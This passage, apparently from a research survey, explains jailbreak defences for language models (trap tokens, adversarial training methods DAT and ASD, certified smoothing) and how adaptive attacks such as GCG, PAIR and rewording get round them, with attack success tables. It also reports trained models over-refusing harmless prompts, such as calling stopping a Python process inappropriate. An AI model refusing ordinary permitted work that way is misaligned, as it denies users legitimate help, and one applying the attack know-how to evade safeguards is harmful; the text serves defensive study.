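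Planted minima cannot explain most of the failures. When Du and colleagues ran GCG on the defended Qwen 2.5 7B, every attack failed, but only 20% of the final suffixes contained a trap token. When they removed any one of the four conditions from the training, at most 1% of attacks succeeded. Ordinary refusal training on the same requests worked less well against AutoDAN, so Snare's training does add some protection, though perhaps not mainly through the traps.

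### What an adaptive attacker would change

An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack to get around it. Du and colleagues tried three adaptations of GCG on Qwen 2.5 7B. One avoided some or all of the trap tokens, another penalised them in the loss, and the third ran for up to 4,000 steps with full knowledge of the traps. None produced a jailbreak, although the average loss kept falling, from 1.19 after 1,000 steps to 0.95 after 4,000.

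These tests leave two of the three explanations open. On the same defended model, a gradient-free random search produced untraceable jailbreaks for 5% of requests, and an attack that rewords the request succeeded on 21%. Harmful prompts without trap tokens therefore exist, and GCG either missed them or was minimising the wrong loss. When a gradient-free search succeeds where a gradient search fails, that is also one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs, although a weak one for text.

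All three adaptations keep GCG's gradient ranking and the token-forcing loss, which Snare trains the model to distort. A stricter test would let the attacker change the objective, how the search proposes prompts and the kind of prompt it may return, then adjust all three after seeing what fails. Nasr and colleagues used this approach to defeat 12 published defences. GCG was also a fairly weak attack here, since it succeeded on only 28% of requests before the defence was applied.

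### Adversarial training and its inner search

Instead of misleading the search, a developer can run it during training and teach the model to resist whatever it finds. Adversarial training solves a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: average over requests r of [ max over x in T(r) of P(harmful reply | x, θ) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and T(r) for the set of allowed prompts that express the request r. The inner problem is a jailbreak search for the best prompt, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights so that even that prompt fails.

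The formula assumes that the inner search finds the maximum. A real search gives only a lower bound on the maximum, and training minimises that bound. Suppose the best prompt for a request succeeds 90% of the time, but the search finds only one that succeeds 20% of the time. Training may cut the 20% to 1% and leave the 90% unchanged. Training can even lower the measured success rate by making successful prompts harder to find, which is the same failure as obfuscated gradients.

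The inner search in adversarial training seems strong enough on images. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts and reached maxima of similar height. Athalye and colleagues found that adversarial training did not obfuscate gradients, and the trained network still classified 47% of small photographs correctly under their attack. On text, the search is less reliable and takes more computation. Developers also have to repeat it during training, because the worst prompt changes whenever the weights do.

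Developers therefore often search over embeddings instead. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) do this in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, but argue that a better inner search solves only part of the problem. A model trained to resist optimised changes to a fixed set of requests may still comply when the same request is written in the past tense or in another language, because the training set never included those versions. Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model to generate many prompts for each harmful reply, then perturbs the embeddings of those prompts to make the model being trained comply.

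A global search over embeddings would cover all texts of the same length, but gradient steps from a given prompt explore only the region near it.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues found a further weakness in the outer problem, which is that training on a fixed refusal teaches the model to begin a refusal but not to recover once it has begun to comply. In their method, ASD, the model writes a reply to an attacked prompt, while a frozen copy of the model is given only the original request. At each token of that reply, training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the copy's.

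They prove that, from any point in the reply, the two models' probabilities of eventually refusing differ by at most √(K/2), where K is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their continuations. If K is 0.02 and the copy refuses 95% of the time, the model under attack refuses at least 85% of the time. If K is 2, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. The training loss only approximates K.

The table shows how many of 100 requests each attack broke, and the share of 250 harmless but alarming-looking prompts that each model answered.

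| Model | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | At least one attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 91 | 92 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 84% |
| with DAT | 6 | 35 | 1 | 11 | 44 | 50% |
| with ASD | 0 | 3 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59 | 70 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 80% |
| with DAT | 2 | 38 | 0 | 15 | 47 | 42% |
| with ASD | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 44% |

Both methods make attacks much harder, but the training for ASD used the same kinds of attack as the test, though on different requests. A new kind of attack might do better. Akhondzadeh and colleagues caution that a zero means only that the search they ran found nothing.

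The min-max formula leaves out ordinary behaviour, which the last column shows. A model that refuses everything solves the formula perfectly, so developers have to add a term that preserves this behaviour. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues removed that term from one round of training, the model answered none of the harmless prompts. Even with the term, their Qwen model called stopping a Python process inappropriate before explaining how to do it. The Qwen model's accuracy on a standard multiple-choice test fell by less than one percentage point, so such tests would not have revealed the problem.

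### What a certificate guarantees

Only a proof that covers the whole feasible set can show that no harmful prompt exists. Randomised smoothing comes closest to such a proof without depending on the model's architecture. For images, the defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. If the winning label leads by enough, no change to the picture below a certain size can overturn the vote. The guarantee holds only with high confidence, because the defender tests only a sample of the possible noise.

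For text, the defender can hide tokens instead of adding noise. The method in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps a few randomly chosen tokens of the prompt, classifies them as safe or harmful, and repeats this many times. It abstains if the vote is too close. Otherwise, it returns the majority label and a certified radius, which is how many tokens can be edited without changing that label.

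We can see where such a radius comes from by counting. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, each vote sees three of them, and an attacker replaces r tokens. A vote that sees none of the replaced tokens cannot change. The share of such votes is

C(20 − r, 3) / C(20, 3)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For r = 2, the share is 816/1,140, or 72%, so the attacker can change at most 28% of the votes. If 90% of the votes were for "harmful", at least 62% still are, and the decision stands. For r = 3, the attacker could change 40% of the votes and bring the share just below half. The certified radius is therefore 2, and even a unanimous vote would raise it only to 3.

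Basing each vote on more of the prompt makes the classifier more accurate but shrinks the certified radius. If each vote uses ten of the 20 tokens, replacing one token affects half of the votes, and the defender can certify nothing. If each vote uses only three tokens, the classifier may be unable to identify what the request is about.

A radius of two or three replaced tokens does not cover a 20-token suffix, let alone a reworded request that shares almost no tokens with the original. *CluCERT* (2025) makes the related criticism that certificates based on masking words are ineffective against attacks that preserve meaning, and proposes smoothing that follows the meaning of the text more closely.

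SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote over the replies. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters have changed, but in tests with GCG and PAIR, attack success declined gradually as more characters changed. The paper derives a probabilistic guarantee from a weaker assumption, under which the attack may still succeed with a small probability ε. Both guarantees cover only attacks that are as fragile as assumed, and a search could look for prompts that are less fragile.

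A guarantee about small changes suits images, where the attacker has to stay close to a clean picture. But a jailbreak only has to preserve the request's intent, and the number of token edits doesn't measure whether it does.
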